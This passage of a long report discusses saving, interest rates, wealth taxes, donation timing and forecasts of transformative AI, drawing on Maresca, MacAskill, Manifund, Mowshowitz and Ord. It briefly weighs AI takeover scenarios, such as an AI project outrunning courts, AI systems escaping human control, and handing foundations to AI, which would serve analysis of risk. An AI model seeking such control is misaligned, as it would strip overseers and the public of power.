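Maresca treats λ = 1 as the main case but thinks the true value could be much higher, because the richest may get most of the control over AI. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a plainer version of the paper that Maresca wrote with a collaborator, adds that many households spend nearly everything on necessities and can't buy into data centres or AI companies.

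Productivity grows 1.8% a year before transformative AI arrives and 30% a year afterwards. Maresca takes the chance of arrival in each year from two sets of forecasts, one from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting website Metaculus. Both allow for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. Maresca notes that these forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, and that the average household probably expects far less change.

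Capital now has two uses. It earns rent, and it also secures AI labour if the AI arrives. The second use adds

*p* × (λ/*k*) × *V*

to the benefit of holding one more unit of capital, where *p* is the chance that the AI arrives next year, *k* is the household's capital, and *V* is the value to the household of all the wages its AI labour would earn. Bonds bring no such benefit. If they paid only as much as capital earned in rent, every household would want to borrow without limit and buy capital. The interest rate therefore has to rise above the rental rate until borrowing no longer pays.

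The table gives the interest rates that result in the model's first year, when the AI has not yet arrived.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra forecasts, one-year rate | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.50% | 10.87% |
| Cotra forecasts, 30-year rate | 7.21% | 12.22% | 12.88% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus forecasts, one-year rate | 3.07% | 16.34% | 17.70% | 18.51% |
| Metaculus forecasts, 30-year rate | 5.66% | 12.47% | 14.11% | 15.44% |

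With λ = 1, competition raises the one-year rate from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. The Metaculus forecasts give the higher figure because they place more probability on the next few years. Raising λ from 1 to 4 has much less effect than raising it from 0 to 1.

Households also save about 80% of output at first. Capital becomes plentiful, which lowers the rental rate, while the interest rate stays high. When λ is 0, households instead draw down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca concedes that the 80% figure is extreme and that real households would respond less, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

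### Saving more without gaining share

In Maresca's model, households don't gain a larger share of AI labour when they all save more. If one household alone raises its capital by 10%, it gets 10% more AI labour (with λ = 1). If every household does the same, the average also rises by 10% and each still gets the average amount. But a household that kept its old capital while the others added 10% would have only 91% of the average, and would permanently lose 9% of its AI labour. Maresca compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

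A commenter on the plainer version objected that this saving isn't wasted, because it would pay for data centres that could bring transformative AI and its benefits sooner. Maresca called the criticism reasonable and added that the extra capital raises later consumption even if the AI never arrives. He said he didn't intend to make strong claims about social welfare, although the paper states that all households would be better off if they could agree to save less. Arrival dates in the model don't depend on investment, so it can't settle whether the extra saving is wasted.

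Real households also differ in how much they can save. Suppose everyone starts with the same capital, but half of them can add 50% to it and the other half can add nothing. With λ = 1, the savers end up with 1.2 times the average amount of AI labour and the others with 0.8 times. With λ = 4, the figures are 1.67 and 0.33. Extra saving wouldn't change anyone's relative position if equal households all saved the same amount, but here it leaves those with no money to spare further behind.

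### What depends on a single allocation date

Wealth matters so much in this model because AI labour is allocated once and forever. A household that is poor on the arrival date can't buy more later, and nobody can build more. In reality, companies would keep making chips and robots, and latecomers could buy shares in them. Maresca leaves the possibility of accumulating AI labour to future research. He also leaves out gradual takeoffs, which he says "might generate different patterns of anticipatory behavior".

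The following example is this report's own reasoning about a gradual allocation, not a result of the paper. In it, AI takes over a tenth of all work each year for ten years, and each year's tenth goes to households in proportion to their wealth at the time. A household that starts with half the average wealth would get half the average amount of AI labour under a single allocation. If it keeps working and gains five percentage points relative to the average each year, it gets 72.5% of the average amount over the ten rounds. If it loses its job early and falls back by five points a year, it gets 27.5%.

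Allocating resources gradually gives people more time to make up for a late start, but also more time to fall behind. Saving early can still help, because an extra dollar held from the beginning counts in all ten rounds of allocation, as long as it keeps pace with everyone else's wealth.

Maresca treats the transition as happening on a single date, which is a fair approximation if takeoff lasts a few weeks, because households have little time to save during it, but a poor one if takeoff lasts decades.

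### What interest rates reveal about expectations

If people were already racing to save for the transition, interest rates should reflect it. In 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made a related argument that didn't involve a race. In their view, people who expect to be much richer soon, or to die, have little reason to save, so either belief should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Since 30- to 50-year real rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly mistaken.

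The two theories predict high interest rates for opposite reasons. Chow and colleagues argue that rates rise because people want to save less. In Maresca's model, people save a great deal, but they demand high interest on loans because they could have used the money to buy capital.

In a simple version of the first theory, the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + η*g*,

where ρ measures impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption and η, as before, measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If ρ is 1%, η is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. With 30% growth it would be 31%. The next table uses these figures to estimate today's 30-year rate if growth might jump from 2% to 30% in ten years' time.

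| Chance that growth jumps to 30% in year ten | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| Certain | 21.7% |

A modest probability of explosive growth soon hardly raises interest rates, because a bond's price is an average over possible futures, and those with ordinary growth account for nearly all of it. An ordinary interest rate is therefore strong evidence that investors as a group aren't confident of explosive growth soon, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

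Rates have risen but are still far from Maresca's figures. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in two decades or more but within the historical range. He thinks such rates are evidence against 30% growth any time soon, but that they couldn't distinguish 5% growth from 3%. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) put the 30-year rate at around 3% by August. *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the ten-year real rate for 2 December.

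Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year rates between late February and late September this year was in real rates, not expected inflation. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks long-term rates may partly reflect hopes of an AI productivity boom (Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). But AI companies can also push up rates by borrowing, even if nobody expects faster growth. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government was also running a deficit of about 6% of GDP.

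The economist Robin Brooks argues in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that deficits rather than AI have kept long-term rates high. When AI shares fell after the midterm elections in November, two-year and ten-year rates fell too, but the rate that bond prices imply for the ten years starting a decade from now did not. One week is weak evidence, particularly as a surprisingly strong jobs report came out during it. And the shares fell over permits and regulation for data centres, which might delay AI without changing anyone's view of its eventual effects.

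### Why good news about AI can lower interest rates

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 AI model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. This complicates the theory, which predicts that rates would rise if the releases raised hopes of growth.

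Rates fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and changed little around the other 13. The result held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single date and when they compared releases with central bank meetings and other scheduled events. The evidence is stronger for the three weeks on either side of a release than for the full six.

In the simple theory, a fall of this size means that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability. Investors are unlikely to have become so much gloomier about growth each time AI improved faster than expected, so the simple theory is probably incomplete.

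A newer paper by Maresca offers one explanation. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe assets can drop almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11% and the extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%. The households in this model differ. As Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism, AI can shift wealth to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to lose income, so they save more and accept lower interest.

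The same economist has published one model in which AI raises rates to 10–16% and another in which it lowers them nearly to zero. The second result matters more to a worker worried about AI. If it is right, a household could save diligently in government bonds or a bank account and still lose most of its share of total wealth, because nearly all the gains would go to shareholders.

Other explanations are possible. Rich people save more of what they gain, so an AI boom that makes them richer could increase the supply of savings. Faster growth could also make government debt safer. Kung and Paron calculate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, because tax revenue would rise much more than spending. But the price of insurance against an American default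 showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against the second explanation.

The effect of a new model on interest rates may also depend on who can use it. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term rates moved one way when a company kept its model private and the other way when it let anyone download and modify it. Andrews and Farboodi report that rates in this study rose after the open releases. The total effect of AI news on rates may therefore be smaller than the private releases alone suggest.

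Some people thought from the start that beliefs about AI couldn't be inferred from interest rates. In the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one commenter granted that extra money might be as valuable after a growth spurt as before, which would weaken the link between those beliefs and rates, but still took a low rate as some evidence that most investors didn't expect AGI soon. Given the release studies, even that inference seems a little strong if it rests on bonds alone.

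In Maresca's first model, the only reason a household gains no share by saving is that everyone else is saving too. Real interest rates of about 3%, rather than double digits, suggest that a general race to save has not begun, so a household that starts early could still get ahead. Its advantage would be smaller if stock prices, which were at record highs in August, already reflect future AI profits.

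### Whether a claim on AI will be worth anything

All these calculations assume that someone who owns shares before the transition will still own them afterwards. Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, argued in a 2024 essay that capital will matter more than ever after AGI. Money can't always buy talent today, because talented people are hard to find and may not want the job. Laine argues that once AI can do the work, anyone with enough money will be able to buy as much talent as they like. He also expects governments to care less about citizens whose labour they no longer need.

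Daniel Kokotajlo disputes Laine's conclusion. In the fast takeoff he expects, the people controlling the leading AI project would soon have little need for anyone's money, and shareholders would have no way to make them pay dividends. The writer Fernando Borretti goes further and thinks no human owner is safe, which would include the founders of the AI companies.

Laine describes what money can buy while sellers still want it and courts still enforce contracts, whereas Kokotajlo describes a world in which one group no longer depends on either. Both could be right at different times. AI companies currently depend heavily on other people's money, as their borrowing shows, and a company that cheated its investors would struggle to raise more. This protects investors as long as the company needs to buy chips, electricity and factories from people it can't coerce.

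Companies have a reason to honor investors' claims while they still need to raise money, and a slower takeoff makes that period longer. If building robots and power stations takes ten years, companies will have to return to investors many times. If it takes only a few months, a company could cheat its investors once and never need them again. Courts and legislatures are also slow, and a major lawsuit can easily outlast a six-month takeoff. A fast takeoff therefore makes it easier to seize investors' property, particularly if one project controls the best AI. If several projects are about equally strong, each has some reason to defend the rules that stop the others from taking its property.

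If AI capabilities grew fast but the economy then grew slowly, the leading project might become powerful enough to ignore the law while other people still owned most factories. It could buy what it needed, and probably would if buying were quicker than fighting, but the owners' security would depend on that choice.

### How taxes change shares

In a slow takeoff, voters and governments have time to change who owns what. Trammell and Patel argue that once wages are negligible, a high, progressive tax on capital, or at least on income from capital, is about the only way to keep inequality from growing. They want the tax to apply worldwide, because owners would otherwise move their capital where taxes were lowest.

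An annual tax reduces an owner's share of wealth more slowly than seizure does. A 2% yearly wealth tax takes about 1% of that share in a six-month takeoff, 18% in ten years and 45% in 30. If wealth grows 100-fold over those 30 years, the owner still ends up about 55 times as rich as at the start. A one-in-ten chance of losing everything has about the same expected cost as five years of the tax.

Most households wouldn't lose from such a tax anyway if the government shared out the proceeds. The table shows household wealth as a multiple or percentage of the average, assuming everyone earns the same return, reinvests it and receives an equal payment from the tax.

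| Wealth at the start | After 6 months | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 18% | 45% |
| 10% of the average | 11% | 26% | 51% |
| The average | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times the average | 9.9 times | 8.4 times | 5.9 times |

Wealth is so concentrated that most people have less than the average, so a tax that could shrink a billionaire's share would increase theirs. In a ten-year takeoff, a household that starts with no wealth would reach 18% of the average without saving any of its wages.

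In Maresca's first model, a government that gave every household an equal amount of AI labour would set λ to 0, and the race to save would stop. The mere possibility of this would weaken the race. If households thought λ was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the direct incentive to accumulate capital would be about half as strong as if they were certain it would be 1.

Governments may not impose such a tax. Kung and Paron point out that the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. They see strong pressure to cut taxes when growth brings a windfall, and almost none to raise them when growth disappoints. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, expects mass unemployment to force politicians to act. Halperin hopes that a much richer society would share some of its gains, but calls redistribution "a really hard problem"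 and is surprised that economists haven't worked on it more. He mentions a universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) but isn't sure what it should look like.

The link between speed and the type of threat is only a tendency. A government can nationalise a company in an afternoon, and in a slow takeoff a ruling group can gradually take over the courts. Taxing whoever controls the AI also requires a government strong enough to collect the tax. A fast takeoff that destroys shareholders' rights would probably destroy the tax authority's power too, so households counting on redistribution would lose along with those that had saved.

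### When an extra dollar of savings matters most

An extra dollar saved matters most to people who need it to get through the transition, which is the exception Scott Alexander allows. It is worth much less if the government pays everyone a generous income, and nothing if someone seizes it.

The household in the first example spends $50,000 a year and loses all its wages at the start of a ten-year takeoff. If its assets grow 100-fold at a steady rate over the decade, starting with $54,000 would cover its spending for about 18 months, and starting with $107,000 would cover the full ten years. Every additional $1,000 at the start would be worth $100,000 at the end.

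## Whether donors should spend before or during the takeoff

Savings are useful to a household for as long as it owns them, but a donor's money is useful only for what it achieves, and some of the things it could achieve have a deadline. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that foundations and universities that keep their endowments and spend about 5% a year in effect assume that money will do at least as much good later as now. In the summer of 2026, he returned to the question of when to donate, this time supposing that a takeoff is near, and started an argument.

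### The case for holding most of the money back

MacAskill thinks large donors should invest now and give most of their money during the intelligence explosion (the takeoff in AI capability). He explains this view in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal podcast conversation with Tom Davidson released on 30 July.

One reason he gives is that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold, which he thinks markets haven't priced in. Another is that money will buy more kinds of help. A charity that doubles its budget today can't quickly find twice as many good employees, but if AI could fully replace them, the charity could buy as much labour as it could afford. Donors could direct AI researchers to defences against engineered pandemics, information security, or neglected theoretical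 subjects such as population ethics. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", when prices are shifting and donors who adapt quickly can act before large institutions do.

They consider several things that could go wrong. New money might crowd out donors' own, lavish spending might attract grifters, and a richer world might offer fewer good causes. Donors' values could also drift while they wait, which they might guard against by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. MacAskill himself worries that effective giving may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

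The most quoted figure, that a large donor might give about 5% of their present budget before the end of 2029, comes from *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* by Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. The figure is based on Manifund's account of an unpublished draft that Forethought shared with a few readers, so it may not be MacAskill's final view.

For a very rich donor, the figure is less extreme than it sounds. Manifund quotes MacAskill as saying good opportunities today are worth "hundreds of millions per year". At $300 million a year, they would absorb about $1 billion between August 2026 and the end of 2029, or 5% of a $20 billion fortune. Someone with $10,000 could put all of it into the best of those opportunities without exhausting them, which may be why MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

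### When other donors own the same shares

Manifund thinks a large donor should give 30–50% by the end of 2029. It distributes donations itself, so it would benefit if donors agreed. Its main argument is that future donors who expect an intelligence explosion already hold AI shares, so their fortunes will grow along with everyone else's. Many of them have promised to give away wealth they can't yet sell.

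Its example is a donor with $1 billion, which would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waited until the money had grown tenfold, the gift would be $10 billion. But other people's giving, now locked up in AI shares, would also have grown tenfold, from $100 billion a year to $1,000 billion. The donor's share of the total, roughly $1,010 billion, would be 1% instead of half.

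The newcomers cause all of that fall, since shares stay fixed when all assets grow at the same rate. The next table shows how the size of the fall depends on the number of newcomers.

| Other donors' yearly giving when the donor finally gives, at today's asset prices | The same after tenfold growth | Share supplied by a $10 billion gift |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (no newcomers) | $10 billion | 50% |
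| $10 billion | $100 billion | 9% |
| $100 billion (Manifund's example) | $1,000 billion | 1% |

A hundred billion dollars a year is a lot to expect, but Anthropic's stock market listing in November has brought some of it closer to being available.

Manifund also assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all funding, so a dollar does half as much good whenever total funding doubles. In the example, total funding rises about 500-fold while the donor's money rises tenfold, so a donor who waits has about one-fiftieth of the impact. Waiting would be the better choice if each doubling of total funding reduced the value of a dollar by less than about 23%. Such a slow decline would be surprising for today's charities, which soon run out of people to hire. It is more plausible if donors can buy thousands of AI researchers, as MacAskill expects.

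A commenter on Manifund's post doubted the returns, arguing that if the chip company Nvidia were obviously going to keep making money for its shareholders for years, more people would already have bought its shares. Someone else replied that obvious AI investments had already far outperformed the wider market. But Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, and a 100-fold gain from here would make it worth a quarter of Davidson's $400 trillion estimate of all the world's productive capital. Returns like that would require the economy to grow enormously.

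### A rule for waiting

A donor should wait only if the investment grows by a larger factor than the one by which the good done per dollar falls. Suppose the investment grows *R*-fold, a dollar does 1/*D* as much good later as it does now, and *p* is the chance that the donor will still be able to use the money. Waiting is better when

*p* × *R* > *D*.

If money grows tenfold, a dollar does half as much good later (*D* = 2), and there is an even chance of being able to use it (*p* = 0.5), then waiting is two and a half times as good as giving now. In Manifund's example, *D* is about 500, so giving now is better even if *p* is 1. If AI labour made each dollar spent later five times as effective, *D* would fall to about 100, and a tenfold return would still be far too small to justify waiting.

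The rule applies to the next dollar, not to a whole fortune, because the best opportunities in each period run out. Suppose one donor supplies nearly all the money for a cause, and within each period, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The best split between present and later spending then doesn't depend on the return, as with savers who have an η of 1. The donor should give 5% now if doubling later spending does 19 times as much good as doubling present spending, 30% if it does about 2.3 times as much, and half if the two do equal good. So even if MacAskill and Manifund agreed about returns, they could still disagree about how much to give now, because they disagree about how important the takeoff period will be for donors.

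### Whether the outcome will already be settled

Zvi Mowshowitz thought MacAskill's position "so bonkers" that he couldn't understand how MacAskill had reached it. In *AI #181*, published on 13 August, he argued that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible to make it go well. In his view, if donors wait, either everyone will be dead or have already lost, or humanity will be winning, funding will be abundant and the most important opportunities will be gone. He accepts hedging across possible futures and saving for personal use, but he objects to investing in AI to give more later, partly because the investment may speed up the problem. This effect is probably small, though, because buying existing shares mostly pays the previous owner.

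In terms of the rule, Mowshowitz argues that *p* is tiny in the bad futures and *D* is huge in the good ones. He may be right, but the claim has to be strong to outweigh the returns that MacAskill expects. If a dollar did as much good later as now, a tenfold return would justify waiting even with a one in ten chance that the outcome was still open, and a 100-fold return would justify it with a one in a hundred chance.

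Carol N, who wrote Manifund's post, partly defended MacAskill in the comments. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so steering towards the best of them is worth far more than preventing extinction. A donor who believes this has more reason to save, since how to steer the future may be clearer during the intelligence explosion.

If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and the average surviving future is a tenth as good as the best possible one, then the expected value of the future is 9% of the best possible. Eliminating extinction risk would raise this to 10%, but doubling the value of the average surviving future would raise it to 18%.

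This answers only part of Mowshowitz's objection. Even if surviving futures differ greatly, the choices that determine which one we get may come early. If a small group seizes control in the first weeks of a fast takeoff, a donor who has ten times as much money by the sixth month may find nobody to fund who can still change the outcome.

Manifund also worries that in the world MacAskill describes, people have already lost their influence. He suggests that a donor could even let "some aligned AI" run a foundation. Manifund replies that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over, and that donors should spend while people still hold some power. MacAskill's plan works best if, for a period, AI can do most research but people can still check and direct it. If AI systems are already trustworthy enough to run a foundation, much of the alignment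 work that donors hoped to buy has been done. If people can no longer control these systems, buying more of their labour could make things worse.

### Whether grants can be made in time

Manifund's other main argument is that organisations grow at their own pace. Their founders have to work out what to do, learn what is useful to other people, and earn trust inside and outside the organisation. Donors need practice too, and the more they give now, the more past grants they can learn from. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best use of money will often be to spend it now so that donors can give more, faster and better at the crucial time. Manifund says this is hard to distinguish from ordinary grants, because both pay for organisations that can expand later.

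The length of the takeoff determines how much growth a donor can wait for. Suppose assets grow 100-fold at a steady rate during the takeoff, and a project must produce results by the end. If the takeoff lasts *T* years and the project needs *d* years, the donor can wait only until assets have grown by a factor of 100^(1 − *d*/*T*) to make the grant.

| Time the project needs | Takeoff of 6 months | Takeoff of 2 years | Takeoff of 10 years |
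|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 46-fold growth | 83-fold | 96-fold |
| 3 months | 10-fold | 56-fold | 89-fold |
| 1 year | must start 6 months before the takeoff | 10-fold | 63-fold |
| 3 years | must start 2½ years before | must start 1 year before | 25-fold |

In a ten-year takeoff, a donor can wait for most of the growth in their investments and still pay for a three-year project, but a six-month takeoff would require even a one-year project to begin beforehand. The deadline may also come before the takeoff ends. If the decisive choices fall halfway through a two-year takeoff, a one-year project must begin on the first day, before the donor's investments have grown.

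AI labour could move a project up the table by shortening it. If a research programme that takes people a year took AI systems a month, a donor could fund it even in a six-month takeoff, with money that had grown 46-fold. This would work better for a mathematical proof or a software defence than for anything that depends on trust, legislation or construction. In a comment on Carol N's post, David Denkenberger gave growing plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories as examples of slow work. He wants this kind of resilience in place well before AGI, because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI approaches.

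Elections also have fixed dates. Manifund suggested that donors could spend far more than a few hundred million dollars a year on politics, given that total spending on the 2026 American elections would be about $20 billion. That total doesn't show that another donation would have changed much, but any chance to influence those elections ended in November, and donors who waited can't influence them even if their money has grown tenfold by 2029.

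A slow takeoff favours waiting in some ways, but it also gives other donors time to sell their shares and governments time to start paying for safety research, both of which reduce how much a late dollar adds. In a fast takeoff, few donors would manage to spend money usefully, so a donor who had already arranged staff, legal structures and access to AI labour might find their money unusually valuable. Because those arrangements would have to be made beforehand, even a donor who means to keep most of their money has a reason to spend some of it early.

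### An earlier model of when to give

Before this dispute, Michael Dickens modeled the same choice mathematically in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his model, donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, investing the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. Everyone dies unless the donors have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives. If humanity survives, the donors benefit from whatever money they have left, and each doubling of that money adds the same benefit.

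| Median date for AGI | Spending the model recommends |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year |
| Around 2050 | up to about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines therefore call for faster spending, but never for more than 5% a year. At that rate, a donor would spend about 16% of their capital between August 2026 and the end of 2029. That is more than MacAskill's reported 5% and less than Manifund's 30–50%.

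Dickens called it a toy model. It assumes that money turns into research instantly, at any scale. MacAskill hopes AI labour will make roughly this possible, but Manifund says it is false of organisations today, so the model probably understates how early donors should start.

In an earlier version of his model, Dickens gave no value to money left over after AGI. The best plan was then to spend much more each decade, and in some conditions everything at once. Mowshowitz's advice is similar, since he too thinks money will achieve little once the outcome is settled. Higher returns favor spending later. When a commenter asked about people's work instead of money, Dickens assumed that effort spent on recruiting grew at 20% a year. With AGI expected around 2050, the best plan in the model was to do nothing but recruit until then.

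### Planning for an early or a late arrival

MacAskill and Mia Taylor had already looked at a related question in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough Forethought research note from January 2026. They asked how much good a given effort would do, which they call its leverage, if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each date is.

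People often argue that preparing for an early takeoff has more leverage, because few others are doing so and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. MacAskill and Taylor reply that the value of reducing this risk also depends on the future it saves, so the impact of work against takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without takeover. The impact of work to improve that future is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

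Taylor and MacAskill estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying their guesses of the chance that humanity clears each of four further hurdles. Each cell of the table lists Taylor's guess first and MacAskill's second.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%; 80.1% | 80%; 86.5% | 75%; 80.1% |
| avoiding other catastrophes | 97%; 98.5% | 96%; 97% | 95%; 95.5% |
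| giving power to people with good enough values | 57%; 16% | 65%; 19.5% | 55%; 13.7% |
| avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between values | 50%; 34.5% | 55%; 41.6% | 40%; 40.1% |
| clearing all four | 21%; 4.4% | 27%; 6.8% | 16%; 4.2% |

(For 2045 the note itself gives 14% and 4.3%, which don't quite match its own inputs.)

Taylor and MacAskill both find 2035 the best of the three dates. An early arrival probably means a faster takeoff and a greater danger that a few people seize power. They think China is more likely to lead if AI arrives late, and they expect power to be more concentrated if China leads. By their figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario.

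Whether someone can achieve that larger cut depends on what they can offer. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably can, so they should plan for 2027. Funders probably can't, because a field with a year or two left would run short of people before money and would struggle to absorb tens of billions of dollars. Effective altruist resources have historically grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply them two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. A later arrival also makes a slower takeoff more likely, which could give donors a long period to hire AI systems as researchers while people still control them. Donors who want to reduce takeover risk should therefore plan for a date closer to 2035.

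They tentatively favour 2045 for work on improving futures without takeover. They expect more safety research by then and a slower takeoff, which would give people more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones. But they are unsure how much anyone could improve such a future. They also expect the AI safety community to have less influence over AI projects than it has now, particularly if a government runs them.

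The estimates are too fragile to settle much. MacAskill and Taylor describe many of the numbers as "illegible guesses" and say they could have ranked 2027 first on another day. MacAskill's estimates of the chance of clearing all four hurdles are also only about a fifth to a quarter of Taylor's. Donors also need to weight leverage by probability. Someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one should plan mainly for 2035 only if their money would do more than twice as much good then.

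Donors who plan for a later takeoff may still need to give now. MacAskill and Taylor mention teaching students about AI risk and backing candidates for junior political office, who may hold more powerful positions in ten years. Both are more useful if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, but a donor would have to pay for them now.

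## Why a fixed number of years to transformation misleads

Savers and donors both need to know how long they have, and forecasters usually answer with a number of years. A forecast like "transformation is five years away" leaves out how wide the range of likely dates is, whether the takeoff starts or ends at that point, which decisions must be made before then, and whether people could still change the date.

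### How wide the range is

In March 2026, Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should spread their expectations for transformative AI over a wide range of dates, rather than expect it either soon or late. Experts disagree with one another about the timing, and most are very unsure themselves.

His main example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon. At that point Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. His estimates by American presidential term were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later ones. By these estimates, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would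 have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

Most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five. Ord thinks this makes some people seem to disagree when they don't. An enthusiast who says AI could transform the world within a few years and a sceptic who says 10 to 20 years is more likely are both right on Ord's own estimates. His median is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad. His 80% range is 3 to 100 years.

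Whether a policy helps or backfires can also depend on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, American limits on chip exports may have kept China behind. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the limits may have helped it get ahead.

Ord worries that ministers who hear about this uncertainty will pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may not agree until it is too late to do much.

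In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) interviewed Ord about 14 mistakes he often sees. One is repeating a forecaster's best guess without the error bars. Several others would make forecasts too early. People extend a trend in test scores without knowing which score would amount to AGI, or assume that spending on chips will keep growing as fast as it has. They also report estimates of when AI could do something as estimates of when it will.

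However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of recent forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Ord's warnings may still apply to forecasts of AGI itself, which nobody can score yet.

### The forecasts of November 2026

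The predicted date of a transformation can shift by much more time than has passed between forecasts. In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had changed little since then and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, the group sharply shortened its forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

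Lifland and colleagues now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI and no human researchers would do better than one with the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo put the chance of nearly the same milestone between 10% and 27%.

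Simple extrapolations of recent trends predicted that the superhuman researcher would arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data about one company. METR also wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to three times.

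Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have overreacted. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, so AI labour would explain less of the acceleration.

Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers what share of researchers they would give up to avoid going back to an older model. The median answer was 40%, which implies a gain of about 1.3 times. This figure understates AI's total contribution because the comparison was with an older model rather than with no AI.

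In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He says a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
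| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
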